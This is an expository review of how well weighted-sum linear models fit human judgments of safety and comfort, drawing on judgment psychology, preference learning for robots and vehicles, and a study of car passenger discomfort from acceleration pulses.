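# How well low-dimensional linear models capture human judgments of safety and comfort

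## What it means for a judgment to be linear in features

A linear model of human judgment predicts how people will rate something, or which of two things they will choose, by multiplying a few measured properties by fixed numbers and adding the results. Engineers use such models to make machines behave in ways that people find safe, comfortable or appropriate, such as when a car brakes or a robot passes a person in a corridor. Because they can't ask people about every possible manoeuvre, they pick properties they expect to matter (speed, distance, or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes), collect ratings or choices for a sample of cases, and compute the numbers that best reproduce the answers. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, noted that algorithms for learning preferences from comparisons had concentrated on linear models,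 typically with hand-coded properties, and that a badly chosen set of properties gives a model that fails to capture what users want.

One can measure whether people's judgments have this form, but doing so requires a little notation and some care in deciding what counts as a good fit.

### Ratings and choices

A feature is a measured property of a situation or behaviour, such as peak acceleration or distance to a person. A weight is the amount by which one unit of a feature raises or lowers the predicted judgment. Write φ for the list of features and w for the list of weights; w·φ then stands for each feature times its weight, all added together. For a rating y, the linear model is

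y = w·φ + error

usually with a constant added so that the scale starts in the right place. Psychologists have long used the same equation. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, apply it to judgments as varied as the likelihood of rain and the prospects of a job candidate, and call the features "cues". The error term collects whatever the sum leaves out, which may be a rater's passing mood, a property nobody measured, or a curve that the straight line cuts across.

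Many studies show people two options and ask which they prefer. The model gives each option a score, and the difference between the scores fixes the probability that a person picks option 1:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(φ1 − φ2)))

This is the logistic rule, also known as the Bradley-Terry rule after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and as the gap widens the probability approaches 1 or 0 along an S-shaped curve. The curve is the same for every pair, so the model still counts as linear and only its weights have to be learned. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the rule as the prevalent approach to pairwise comparisons and notes that it accommodates unreliable raters. The rule assumes, however, that people waver often when the scores are close and rarely when they are far apart. *Specifying Reward Functions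 for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) calls this assumption limiting but adopts it for part of its evaluation, along with a score that is linear in the features.

A linear model might score how a robot passes a pedestrian using a weight of −2 per metre per second of speed and +1 per metre of distance. Robot A passes at 1 m/s, 1 m away, and scores −2 + 1 = −1. Robot B passes at 0.5 m/s, 0.8 m away, and scores −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. B's score is 0.8 higher, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that B is chosen over A about seven times in ten. The same probability could describe one person whose choices vary or a group of people who disagree.

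The ratio of the weights expresses the trade-off between speed and distance, so slowing down by half a metre per second makes up for passing one metre closer. The overall size of the weights reflects how consistent the choices are, so doubling both raises B's probability to 0.83 without changing the ranking of the robots. The weights also depend on the units. If distance were measured in centimetres, its weight would be 0.01, but distance would matter just as much.

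### Curvature, interaction and context

People's judgments can depart from a weighted sum in three ways, the simplest of which is a curved response to a single feature. In the robot example, a weighted sum adds half a point for an extra half metre of distance, whether the robot moves from 0.5 m away to 1 m or from 5 m to 5.5 m. A pedestrian would probably welcome the first change but hardly notice the second. An additive model can represent this because it sums a separate function of each feature, and each function may bend, level off or jump. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a jump, in which some people deciding which patient should receive a kidney considered whether a patient had any dependents but not how many.

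Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. In a model that is linear in speed and distance, slowing from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s adds one point to a robot's score at any distance, although the change plausibly matters a great deal at arm's length and very little across a hall. Adding separate curves for speed and distance cannot reproduce that pattern, whatever their shape. Some models of road risk include an interaction. For example, the driving risk field multiplies the probability of a hazardous event by its severity, so severity has no effect where the probability is zero. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) includes the driving risk field among the models it compares with its own.

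Context dependence is an interaction in which the situation changes how much a feature matters, or in which direction. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a robot arm in a kitchen. When the stove is off, the arm's distance from it is irrelevant, so the arm may pass right over it. As the stove heats up, distance matters more. In their account, the person's preference for safety over efficiency stays the same, and only the importance of the feature changes. The direction of a feature's effect can also change, since coming closer may count against a robot that is passing by but in favour of one that is handing over a cup.

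All of these departures are relative to a list of features. Between 0.5 m and 1 m, the quantity 1/distance falls from 2 to 1; between 5 m and 5.5 m it falls only from 0.2 to about 0.18. A judgment that is a steep curve in distance may therefore be a straight line in 1/distance. He and colleagues had earlier fitted drivers' ratings of risk, on a scale from 0 to 10, for cars merging in front of them in a simulator:

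perceived risk = 9.384 − 2.473·ln(gap) + further terms

where the gap is the smallest clearance in metres and the further terms cover the merging car's braking and the driver's gender and years with a licence. The model is linear in the logarithm of the gap, so halving the gap adds 1.7 points whether it shrinks from 20 m to 10 m or from 10 m to 5 m.

A well-chosen feature can also capture an interaction. Time headway is the time a car needs to reach the current position of the car ahead, and *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving* (2023) treats its inverse as a measure of risk. Inverse headway is speed divided by distance, so a model linear in this one feature already makes the effect of speed depend on distance. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues similarly learn a version of each feature that depends on context, and a weighted sum can then combine these versions.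 For instance, the learned stove distance takes the same value everywhere when the stove is cold.

Any rule can be made linear by redefining its features. At the extreme, the judgment itself could be the only feature. The claim worth testing is that a few features, chosen before anyone looked at the judgments, predict them with a single set of weights. This claim fails under feature misspecification, which occurs when the model's features don't match those people respond to because one is missing, wrongly measured or in the wrong form.

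### How good is a good fit?

For ratings, the usual measure is R-squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions account for. Always predicting the average rating scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. For choices, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of choices that the model predicts correctly, and a coin toss would score 0.5. Both measures overstate how well a model predicts when researchers compute them on the data used to set its weights, because a model with enough freedom can fit the quirks of a sample. To avoid this, researchers can fit the model on one part of the data and measure its held-out accuracy on the rest. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a common version, in which the analyst divides the data into several equal parts, holds out each in turn and averages the scores.

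Even a held-out score means little alone, because people disagree with each other and with themselves. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that disagreement. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated it in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*. Their participants rated how safe they would feel in 494 street scenes from Huddersfield, England, on a scale from 1 to 5, and two people looking at the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. The researchers randomly split each image's raters into two halves, averaged the ratings in each half, and found a correlation of 0.356 between the two sets of averages across images. A standard correction for using only half the raters raised this to a reliability of 0.525. The ceiling on the correlation is the square root of the reliability, which they report as 0.737, though it is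 closer to 0.725, a difference too small to matter here. Their own system, which classified images from machine-written captions, reached a correlation of 0.262, or 35% of the ceiling.

A perfect model of those averages would have an R-squared of only about one half. The highest correlation a model can reach also depends on how many people rated each image. By the same estimate, it is 0.366 with one rating per image and 0.870 with twenty. Two equally good models can therefore have very different correlations if one study collected more ratings per image.

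The ceiling is calculated differently for choices. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), ten people chose between the same pairs of sentences. Predicting each person's choice from the majority vote of the other nine gives a lower bound on the ceiling, and including the person's own vote in the majority gives an upper bound.

Liang puts the reference points together in a measure called completeness:

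completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

Completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that a model captures. Suppose a linear model gets 80% of choices right where a coin toss gets 50%. Its completeness is 0.86 if the best achievable accuracy is 85%, but only 0.67 if the best is 95%. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) makes the same point about economic theories, where equal accuracy in two problems can correspond to quite different levels of completeness.

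When many people have judged each case, an analyst can estimate the lowest achievable error by taking the most accurate single prediction for every case. Otherwise, a more flexible model, such as a neural network, has to serve as the benchmark. If the flexible model beats the linear one on the same features, the linear model is probably missing curves or interactions. If it does no better and both fall well below the noise ceiling, an unmeasured feature is the more likely problem. Flexible models need a lot of data, however, so their worse performance on a small sample proves little. In one of the kidney studies that Cousins and colleagues analysed, logistic models fitted to each person separately averaged 90% accuracy, while random forests, which combine many decision trees, averaged only 86%.

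### Prediction, description and transfer

A model that scores well on held-out data can predict judgments like those it was fitted on. It may still not describe how people make those judgments, and it may predict poorly in new situations.

Cousins and colleagues show that a linear model can predict choices well while misdescribing the rule behind them. They simulated a decision-maker that chooses between two patients who need a kidney. Its rule gives one point to the patient who stands to gain more years of life, one to any patient with dependents and one to any patient who has waited more than six years, then adds random noise to the difference and picks the leader. Two of the three criteria are thresholds. A logistic model still predicted 74% of the choices, against 76% for a model that could learn steps. The noise limits both scores, since no model can do better than chance when the patients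 tie on points. But the logistic model counts every additional year of waiting equally, when only passing the six-year threshold matters. Psychologists who modelled expert judges also found that weighted sums often fit rules of other shapes this well, so high accuracy is weak evidence about how a person reaches a judgment.

Transfer can fail even after careful held-out testing. Parkinson and colleagues compared their deployed system with one that scored 44% higher on a benchmark of 49 images from a different country. The higher-scoring system did no better on the Huddersfield ratings, with a correlation of 0.250 against 0.262 for the deployed system. Neither system was a simple weighted sum, and extra flexibility does not prevent this kind of failure. Liang reports that flexible algorithms predicted choices between risky options better than economic models did within one dataset, but worse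 when trained on one dataset and tested on another, especially when the new dataset contained different lotteries. A simple model that is roughly right may transfer better than a flexible one. Researchers still have to state where it applies, as He and colleagues do by limiting their merging formula to gaps under 33 m.

### From a score to an objective

Transfer matters so much to engineers because they seldom use the weighted sum only for prediction. Once a machine is built or trained to choose actions that maximise w·φ, the sum is its reward function (or, with the sign reversed, its cost function). The robot with weights of −2 on speed and +1 on distance would score highest by standing still at the far end of the building. A linear score that varies at all has no maximum inside the range of possible feature values, so maximising it pushes behaviour to the edge of that range, often well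 beyond anything that people rated. Designers add further features, such as progress towards a goal, to counter this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns more generally that fitting a reward to comparisons and then using it to train behaviour may give suboptimal results.

A weighted sum can also serve as a constraint, w·φ ≤ limit, which rules out any behaviour whose score is above the limit. If we reverse the signs in the robot example so that the score measures discomfort, and set the limit at 0.5, robot A, which scores 1, may not pass as it did, but robot B, which scores 0.2, may. Under a reward function, A could make up for its discomfort by saving enough time, but a constraint does not allow this trade. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) uses limits of this kind for driving, where drivers differ in their routes and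 preferences but share rules such as keeping an appropriate distance. A learned constraint is a limit that a machine infers from demonstrations, ratings or corrections instead of receiving it from an engineer.

Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations by a person or another expert and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best choice, or close to it. If the reward is linear in the features, it searches for weights under which the best behaviour accumulates, on average, the same feature totals as the expert's.

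The linear form makes it possible to learn from few examples. According to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), comparisons among as few as p + 1 well-chosen examples can suffice for p features, or three for the two-feature robot. The guarantee requires the true reward to be linear in those features, and in practice this is generally unknown. Learning from demonstrations is also ambiguous, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) observes that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this ambiguity matters because two rewards that fit a person's past behaviour equally well can lead to different actions once the environment changes.

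## Expert judgments in psychology

Psychologists fitted weighted sums to people's judgments long before engineers built such sums into machines. In 1923 Henry Wallace proposed using linear models to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind", as Dawes recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). From the 1950s researchers fitted such models to the judgments of doctors, clinical psychologists, loan officers and weather forecasters. They usually gave each person many cases, described by the same features, and asked for a judgment of each. These studies are the oldest and largest body of evidence on whether judgments are linear. Few of them concern safety or comfort, but they show how closely a weighted sum can follow a skilled person's judgments, and why even a close fit leaves many questions unanswered.

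### The lens model

Most of this work uses the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik set out in 1952. It treats a judgment and the outcome being judged as two separate functions of the same features. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates the model with a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Pathologists coded features of biopsy slides and judged how severe each patient's disease was, and the researcher compared those judgments with how many months each patient lived.

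The analyst fits one linear model to the judgments and another to the outcomes. The accuracy of the judge is then

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

where

- r_a, called achievement, is the correlation between judgments and outcomes;
- R_s is the correlation between the judgments and the linear model of the judge;
- R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the linear model of the outcome;
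- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two linear models, so it is high when the judge weights the features much as the world does;
- C is the correlation between what the two linear models leave over.

The equation comes from splitting each judgment and each outcome into the part its linear model predicts and a remainder. Least-squares fitting makes the remainders uncorrelated with every feature, so the predicted part of one can't correlate with the remainder of the other. That leaves the product of the two predicted parts and the product of the two remainders, which are the two terms on the right.

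For a machine that has to suit people, R_s matters most because the judgment itself is the target. A passenger's rating of a ride, for example, has no later outcome to check it against. Psychologists often call R_s "consistency", but erratic judging is only one part of the model's error term, and every part lowers R_s.

### Five decades of results

In a 2007 working paper, Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 259 task environments from 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006, covering almost 320,000 judgments. R_s, the correlation between a judge's answers and the predictions of a linear model fitted to them, averaged 0.80, so the model accounted for about 64% of the variation in a typical judge's answers. R_s ranged from 0.29 to 1.00 across environments, but the group averages stayed between 0.74 and 0.85 however the tasks were grouped. It averaged 0.84 in field studies and 0.80 in laboratory studies.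 Their published 2008 version covers 249 environments from 86 papers and again reports fairly high achievement on average.

An R_s of 0.80 may overstate how well the linear model captures judgments, because researchers generally computed it on the same judgments they used to set the weights. Even random ratings yield an average R-squared of k/(n − 1) when an analyst fits k features to n cases. In one study, psychologists and psychiatrists used 19 features to judge how likely 40 patients were to become violent. A regression on all 19 would reach an R-squared of about 0.49 even if the ratings were random. Overfitting is a much smaller problem in most of the environments that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled. With three features and 88 cases, their average number of judgments per person, random ratings would yield an R-squared of only about 0.03.

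Judges' inconsistency, by contrast, lowers R_s. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average reliability of 0.78 for professional judgments, meaning the correlation between a person's answers to the same cases on two occasions. That puts the noise ceiling on R_s at √0.78, or about 0.88. A linear model with an R_s of 0.80 therefore captures about 82% of the variation that any model could predict, though the 0.80 and the 0.78 come from different sets of studies.

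Kaufmann and colleagues also corrected for measurement error directly. Across 47 tasks in which judges received no feedback, the correction raised R_s from 0.77 to 0.85. In the medical tasks, it raised R_s from 0.81 to 0.96, close to a perfect linear fit. The overall value of 0.85 leaves about 28% of the repeatable variation to curves, interactions and missing features. That value is less secure, however, because it dropped to 0.66 when they estimated the effect of unpublished studies.

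### Why a small nonlinear term proves little

The average C in Karelaia and Hogarth's data was only 0.05. With the other terms at their averages, the linear part of the equation adds 0.51 to a judge's accuracy and the nonlinear part adds about 0.02. Kaufmann and colleagues left C out of their analysis because earlier work had found it small.

That is reasonable when the question is accuracy, but it doesn't show that people judge linearly. C compares the residuals of two models, so it detects nonlinearity in someone's judgments only if the outcome is nonlinear in a similar way. Suppose a clinician rates patients by multiplying the severity of two symptoms, while the course of the illness depends on their sum plus chance. C is then zero even though the clinician's judgments are nonlinear. In many of the laboratory tasks, C could hardly have been anything but zero, since the experimenters generated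 the outcomes themselves. When papers on such tasks gave no value for C, Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero.

C can also rise because both the judge and the outcome depend on a feature that the analyst omitted. C averaged 0.03 when experimenters gave judges the features and 0.13 when judges had to find or assess them. It averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that judges who gathered their own evidence were using information that the investigators had not modelled. R_s was almost the same whether judges were given the features or had to find or assess them (0.81 and 0.79), so the fit of the linear model would not have revealed the missing features.

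### Replacing judges with their linear models

Judges' answers correlated 0.55 with outcomes on average, while linear models of the same judges correlated 0.64. Psychologists call replacing a judge with such a model "bootstrapping". In the lens equation, this means setting R_s to 1, which leaves G·R_e. The model applies the judge's weights the same way every time, unaffected by tiredness, boredom or the previous case.

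The linear model's advantage was only 0.01 for experts, compared with 0.11 for novices. A linear model removes an expert's useful nonlinear knowledge along with the noise, and Karelaia and Hogarth found that its advantage was smaller when C was larger. They caution that only tests on new cases can establish how accurate these models are.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, compared judges with linear models of their judgments on 52 tasks, again without feedback. The models did better on 42 of them, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. After correcting for measurement error on 44 tasks, Kaufmann and Wittmann put the gain at 0.23. This figure is too high because it is the models' corrected accuracy (0.77 × 0.81, or 0.62) minus the judges' uncorrected accuracy (0.39). With the judges' corrected accuracy (0.45), the gain would be 0.17.

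Whether a linear model beats the judge it was fitted to can also depend on the form of the features. In a 1976 study, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time and the linear models of their judgments about 72%. Individually, 77% of the officers beat their own models. Several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, with a few extreme values. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg rescaled the ratios, refitted the models to the same judgments, and found that 72% of the models now beat their officers.

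### Why rough weights do well

Dawes at first believed that these models worked because they kept an expert's sound principles and removed the noise from the expert's judgments. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he withdrew that explanation, writing "I was wrong." An assistant had built 10,000 linear models for each of several data sets, using random weights with signs set so that each feature counted in the sensible direction. The random models predicted outcomes about as well as the models of the experts, and equal weights did better still. The figures below, from the 1979 paper, are correlations with the true outcome.

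| What the judges predicted | Judges | Linear models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
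| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights were more accurate than weights fitted to the outcomes in three of the four tasks with a held-out comparison. Fitted weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 cases per feature before trusting them over equal ones.

Dawes attributes the success of linear models partly to the features people choose, which usually have a conditionally monotone relation to the outcome. This means that a higher value of a feature predicts a change in the same direction whatever the values of the other features. For example, applicants with better test scores tend to do better at any given level of past grades. Dawes and a colleague simulated nonlinear rules with this property and found that weighted sums approximated them closely. Measurement error also makes linear models fit better.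 If a rule requires two features to each pass a threshold, its boundary has a sharp corner, but when the features are measured with error, the best boundary between cases becomes smoother and approaches a straight line.

The weights matter little because accuracy barely changes near the best weights, a property decision researchers call a flat maximum. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80 even though their weights are reversed. Dawes concludes that the expertise lies in knowing which features to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the score, and that a formula can do the adding.

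The flat maximum is less reassuring for an engineer who wants to use the weights as an objective. If a machine has a fixed budget to divide between X and Y, maximising X + 2Y spends all of it on Y, while maximising 2X + Y spends all of it on X. The flat maximum also requires that the features not conflict, a condition that Dawes states. The two scores have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, but zero when X and Y have a correlation of −0.8. Features often conflict once a designer has discarded the options that are worse on every count, because an option can then improve on one feature only by giving up some of another.

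### The Denver police bullet

Dawes's main practical example is a safety dispute from 1974, when the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones. The police argued that the old bullets too often left a person able to shoot back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-point bullets caused far worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets.

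The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the question of what a bullet should do from what each bullet does. Policymakers named three features: stopping effectiveness (the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. Since the policymakers could not agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman weighted the three features equally. With this method, they found a bullet with more stopping effectiveness and less risk of injury than the standard one, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

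The weighted sum mattered less than this suggests. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other bullet was better on one count without being worse on another. Any sensible set of weights would have chosen one of those eight. The equal weights also counted harm roughly twice as heavily as stopping effectiveness, because injury and harm to bystanders each got a full share even though the experts' ratings of the two were almost perfectly correlated. Hammond and Adelman showed that a sum of the right features could settle an argument, partly because people had to say which features they cared about, but they did not test whether anyone's view of an acceptable bullet was linear in the three features.

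### A product that looks like a sum

A linear model can fit data well even when the rule that generated the data is not linear, as with the ellipses in the last row of the table. The experimenters set each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products. This formula has no linear terms, yet an equally weighted sum of the three features correlated 0.97 with the values.

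A smaller case shows why. Suppose a person's judgment is exactly y = x1·x2, and a researcher asks about all nine combinations of the values 1, 2 and 3. The best linear fit is

predicted y = 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 4

The linear model has an R-squared of 0.92 and is never off by more than 1. At (3,3) it predicts 8 when the true value is 9, and at (1,3) it predicts 4 when the true value is 3. With ordinary rating noise added, few researchers would notice a problem.

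The linear model fits poorly outside that range. At (6,6) it predicts 20, but the true judgment is 36. If x1 is the chance of a crash and x2 is its severity, the model underrates the worst combination by almost half. At (0,6), where a severe crash has no chance of happening, it predicts 8 instead of 0. These errors occur because the model gives x1 a constant effect of 2 per unit, while the real effect of x1 is x2 per unit. The average of x2 was 2 only because the researcher chose values from 1 to 3.

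Even the good fit inside the range depends on the values being positive, which makes the product conditionally monotone, meaning that raising either feature always raises the judgment. If each feature instead takes the values −1, 0 and 1, the same rule gives a judgment that increases with x1 when x2 is 1 but decreases with x1 when x2 is −1. The best linear fit is then a flat line with an R-squared of zero. A weighted sum approximates interactions well when they change only the size of an effect, but poorly when they reverse its direction.

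### Fit and mental process

As the simulated kidney choices showed, a weighted sum can fit choices produced by a different kind of rule. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, called a model "paramorphic" if it simulates a judge's answers without implying that the judge computes a weighted average.

Some of the field's best-known data contain direct evidence of nonlinear judgment. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book began the debate over clinicians and formulas, had collected clinicians' ratings of mental disorder based on profiles of scores on a personality test. Yoav Ganzach reanalysed these ratings in *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) and found that models that included the scatter of scores within a profile fitted better than the linear model. For example, profiles of 60, 60, 60 and 50, 50, 80 have the same equally weighted sum, but a clinician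 might find the second more worrying because of its one high score. The departures from linearity were systematic and made psychological sense, which is evidence that they were not just noise. Ganzach returned to the same data in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment* (2000) and found that the clinicians gave signs of illness too much weight relative to signs of health, compared with a linear model of the patients' actual diagnoses.

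Dawes agrees that the models are paramorphic, meaning that they reproduce judgments without necessarily describing the process behind them, but he answers that they still predict outcomes better than the judges do. Hogarth and Karelaia (2007), in *Heuristic and Linear Models of Judgment*, similarly describe people as judging "as if" they used linear models. Dawes's defence applies to cases like those already judged, but not to the extreme cases that a machine might find by searching for them.

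Karelaia and Hogarth concede that their method assumes linear processing and that people may judge differently in many tasks. They are especially concerned about people who switch between features that carry overlapping information, relying on different ones in different cases. A single set of weights averages over this switching, so the model doesn't show it. In 2016 Kaufmann and Wittmann noted that no one had yet compared linear with nonlinear models of judges after correcting the linear ones for measurement error. Researchers therefore had not established how much nonlinear models would improve on linear ones overall.

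## Discomfort from acceleration in a car seat

Passengers' ratings of a ride should be easy to model as a weighted sum, because an experimenter can describe the ride with a few physical quantities and vary them systematically. De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) did this with short movements of a simulated car in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*. They expected discomfort to rise linearly with both peak acceleration and peak jerk. Driving controllers are often based on the same idea. For example, the controller in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) penalises both. Discomfort did rise linearly with acceleration, but for about half the participants, higher jerk was associated with slightly less discomfort.

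### Turning discomfort into numbers

The simulator was the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform. Twenty-three university staff and students sat in the driver's seat with their eyes closed while the platform moved them forwards, backwards, left or right. Each movement, or pulse, was a push in one direction and an equal push back, with acceleration following either a sine wave or a triangular wave. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³. The platform could reproduce 34 combinations of shape, acceleration and jerk. With four directions, that made 136 pulses, and each participant felt every pulse once, in random order.

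Participants rated the pulses by magnitude estimation, a method in which people choose numbers in proportion to what they feel. The researchers presented an average pulse three times and told participants to call its discomfort 100, so a pulse that felt twice as uncomfortable would get 200. Because people use numbers differently, participants also gave a number to each of seven labels at the end: excellent, very good, good, so-so, bad, very bad and terrible.

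For each person, the researchers fitted a curve to these seven numbers:

number = a × (position of the label)^b

where excellent is in position 1 and terrible in position 7. The curve fitted almost perfectly, with a median exponent b of 1.33. At that exponent, the step from excellent to very good adds 1.5a to the number, while the step from very bad to terrible adds 2.5a. The researchers then ran the curve backwards to convert every rating into a position on the seven-step scale, with fractions between the labels.

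This conversion affects the test of linearity, because discomfort that rises in a straight line on the label scale would curve upwards in the original numbers. It also treats the seven labels as equally spaced, though nobody had measured the spacing. But the researchers based the conversion curve on how participants used the labels, not on how their ratings changed with acceleration, so the conversion did not guarantee a straight line.

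As a check, the researchers fitted an ordinal regression, which uses only the order of the labels and estimates the boundaries between them, and got similar results. For a forward sine pulse with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³, the boundaries fell at 0.28, 0.56, 0.89, 1.23, 1.89 and 2.12 m/s². The first four are about 0.3 m/s² apart, consistent with the even spacing a straight line implies, but "bad" covers 0.66 m/s² and "very bad" only 0.23. The top boundary is an extrapolation, because the strongest pulse tested was 2 m/s². The ordinal model doesn't require the labels to be evenly spaced, but it still assumes that acceleration affects them through a weighted sum of features.

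### How well the weighted sum fitted

The researchers fitted a separate regression to each participant's ratings, adding or dropping features and interactions according to how much they improved the fit. The median adjusted R-squared was 0.75, and the middle half of participants fell between 0.66 and 0.80. These figures are probably somewhat high because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the features, set the weights and measure the fit, although the adjustment does penalise extra features. Participants felt each pulse only once, so their ratings can't be used to estimate a noise ceiling. The unexplained quarter of the variance could come from inconsistent ratings or from curvature that the model lacks.

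Acceleration raised discomfort in 22 of the 23 participants, by a median of 2.36 steps per m/s². The remaining participant's ratings formed a saddle shape and had the worst fit, with an adjusted R-squared of 0.43. Jerk had a much smaller, inconsistent effect. Higher jerk reduced discomfort in 12 people, increased it in 6 and showed no effect in 5. Height, weight, age and sex did not explain these differences.

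A single model for all participants gave

discomfort = constant + 2.297·A − 0.052·J − 0.283·triangle + A·(0.247·backward + 0.690·sideways − 0.317·triangle)

where A is peak acceleration, J is peak jerk, and each word stands for 1 if it describes the pulse and 0 if it doesn't. The full model has two further terms for direction, but each is only 0.005 in size. For a forward sine pulse, going from the weakest to the strongest acceleration adds 3.7 steps of discomfort. Going from the lowest to the highest jerk takes away 0.7.

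The terms in brackets are interactions. Raising acceleration from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s² adds about 2.3 steps when the car moves forwards and 3.0 when it moves sideways. So a sideways pulse is 0.3 steps worse than a forward one at 0.4 m/s² and 1.4 steps worse at 2 m/s². Adding a fixed amount for sideways motion could not reproduce this growing difference. The researchers had expected sideways motion to be worse because the seat gives less support in that direction.

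An engineer can handle this interaction easily, because direction changes the size of acceleration's effect without reversing it. Multiplying sideways acceleration by 1.3 before adding it up would make the pooled model almost additive again. But this multiplier wouldn't suit everyone, since only 9 of the 23 individual models included a stronger effect of acceleration for sideways motion, and in those nine the extra effect was typically about twice the pooled figure.

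### One number for vibration

Engineers already had an official measure of comfort. *Mechanical vibration and shock*, part 1 of ISO 2631 (International Organization for Standardization), explains how to reduce whole-body vibration to one number. The current edition dates from 1997, with an amendment from 2010, and a new version is in draft.

The calculation starts with frequency weighting, a filter that strengthens or weakens each frequency in the recorded acceleration according to how strongly people are thought to respond to it. As Pitts explains in *An Introduction to ISO 8041 Human Response to Vibration*, the revised standard replaced two main weighting curves with five for different kinds of exposure. The next step is the root mean square (r.m.s.), which squares the filtered acceleration, averages it over the measurement time T and takes the square root:

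a_w = √( (1/T) ∫ a(t)² dt )

The last step combines the three axes, with fixed multipliers k:

a_v = √( k_x²·a_x² + k_y²·a_y² + k_z²·a_z² )

The German engineering association VDI calls this the vibration total value. Its square is a weighted sum of squared accelerations. The value itself isn't a weighted sum of accelerations, since equal vibration along two axes counts 1.4 times as much as vibration along one, not twice as much. The method therefore assumes that the axes don't interact in any other way, that each frequency has the same relative importance in weak and strong vibration, and that the order of events doesn't matter.

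Averaging also gives little weight to a jolt in a long quiet ride. The r.m.s. value of a one-second pulse is a tenth as large when averaged over 100 seconds as when averaged over the pulse alone. ISO acknowledges that the r.m.s. method underestimates the effects of vibration with substantial peaks, and offers other methods when the crest factor, the ratio of the peak to the r.m.s. value, exceeds 9. Before frequency weighting, a lone one-second sine pulse has a crest factor above 9 only if the average covers more than 40 seconds.

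Laboratory evidence for the weightings is mixed. Schust, in *Examination of the Frequency-weighting Curve for Accelerations Measured on the Seat*, cites earlier work that, contrary to the standard, found frequency had only a small effect on discomfort from vertical vibration. That work also found no difference between the levels of fore-and-aft and sideways vibration that people called uncomfortable, so the stronger dislike of sideways motion among de Winkel's participants may be specific to single pushes.

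De Winkel and colleagues tested the vibration measure on their pulses by using it as the only feature in a linear model for each person. The median adjusted R-squared was 0.24. They think the frequency weighting caused the poor fit, because the filtered values had a correlation of only 0.49 with peak acceleration, the feature that participants responded to most. This is a harsh test, since engineers mostly apply the method to sustained vibration, but passengers do feel single pushes when a car brakes or changes lanes.

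The shock measure in another part of the standard did better, with a median of 0.61, although ISO designed it to predict harm to the spine. It estimates how the spine responds to a movement, raises each peak of that response to the sixth power, adds the results and takes the sixth root, so the largest peak dominates the total. A second peak half as large adds less than 0.3%. A model of perceived motion intensity, based on the balance organs of the inner ear, reached 0.64.

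Both of these measures follow peak acceleration closely. Perceived intensity correlated 0.98 with it, so peak acceleration alone would probably reach about 0.64. By this estimate, peak acceleration accounts for most of the model's fit, and direction, shape, jerk and the interactions account for most of the remaining rise to 0.75.

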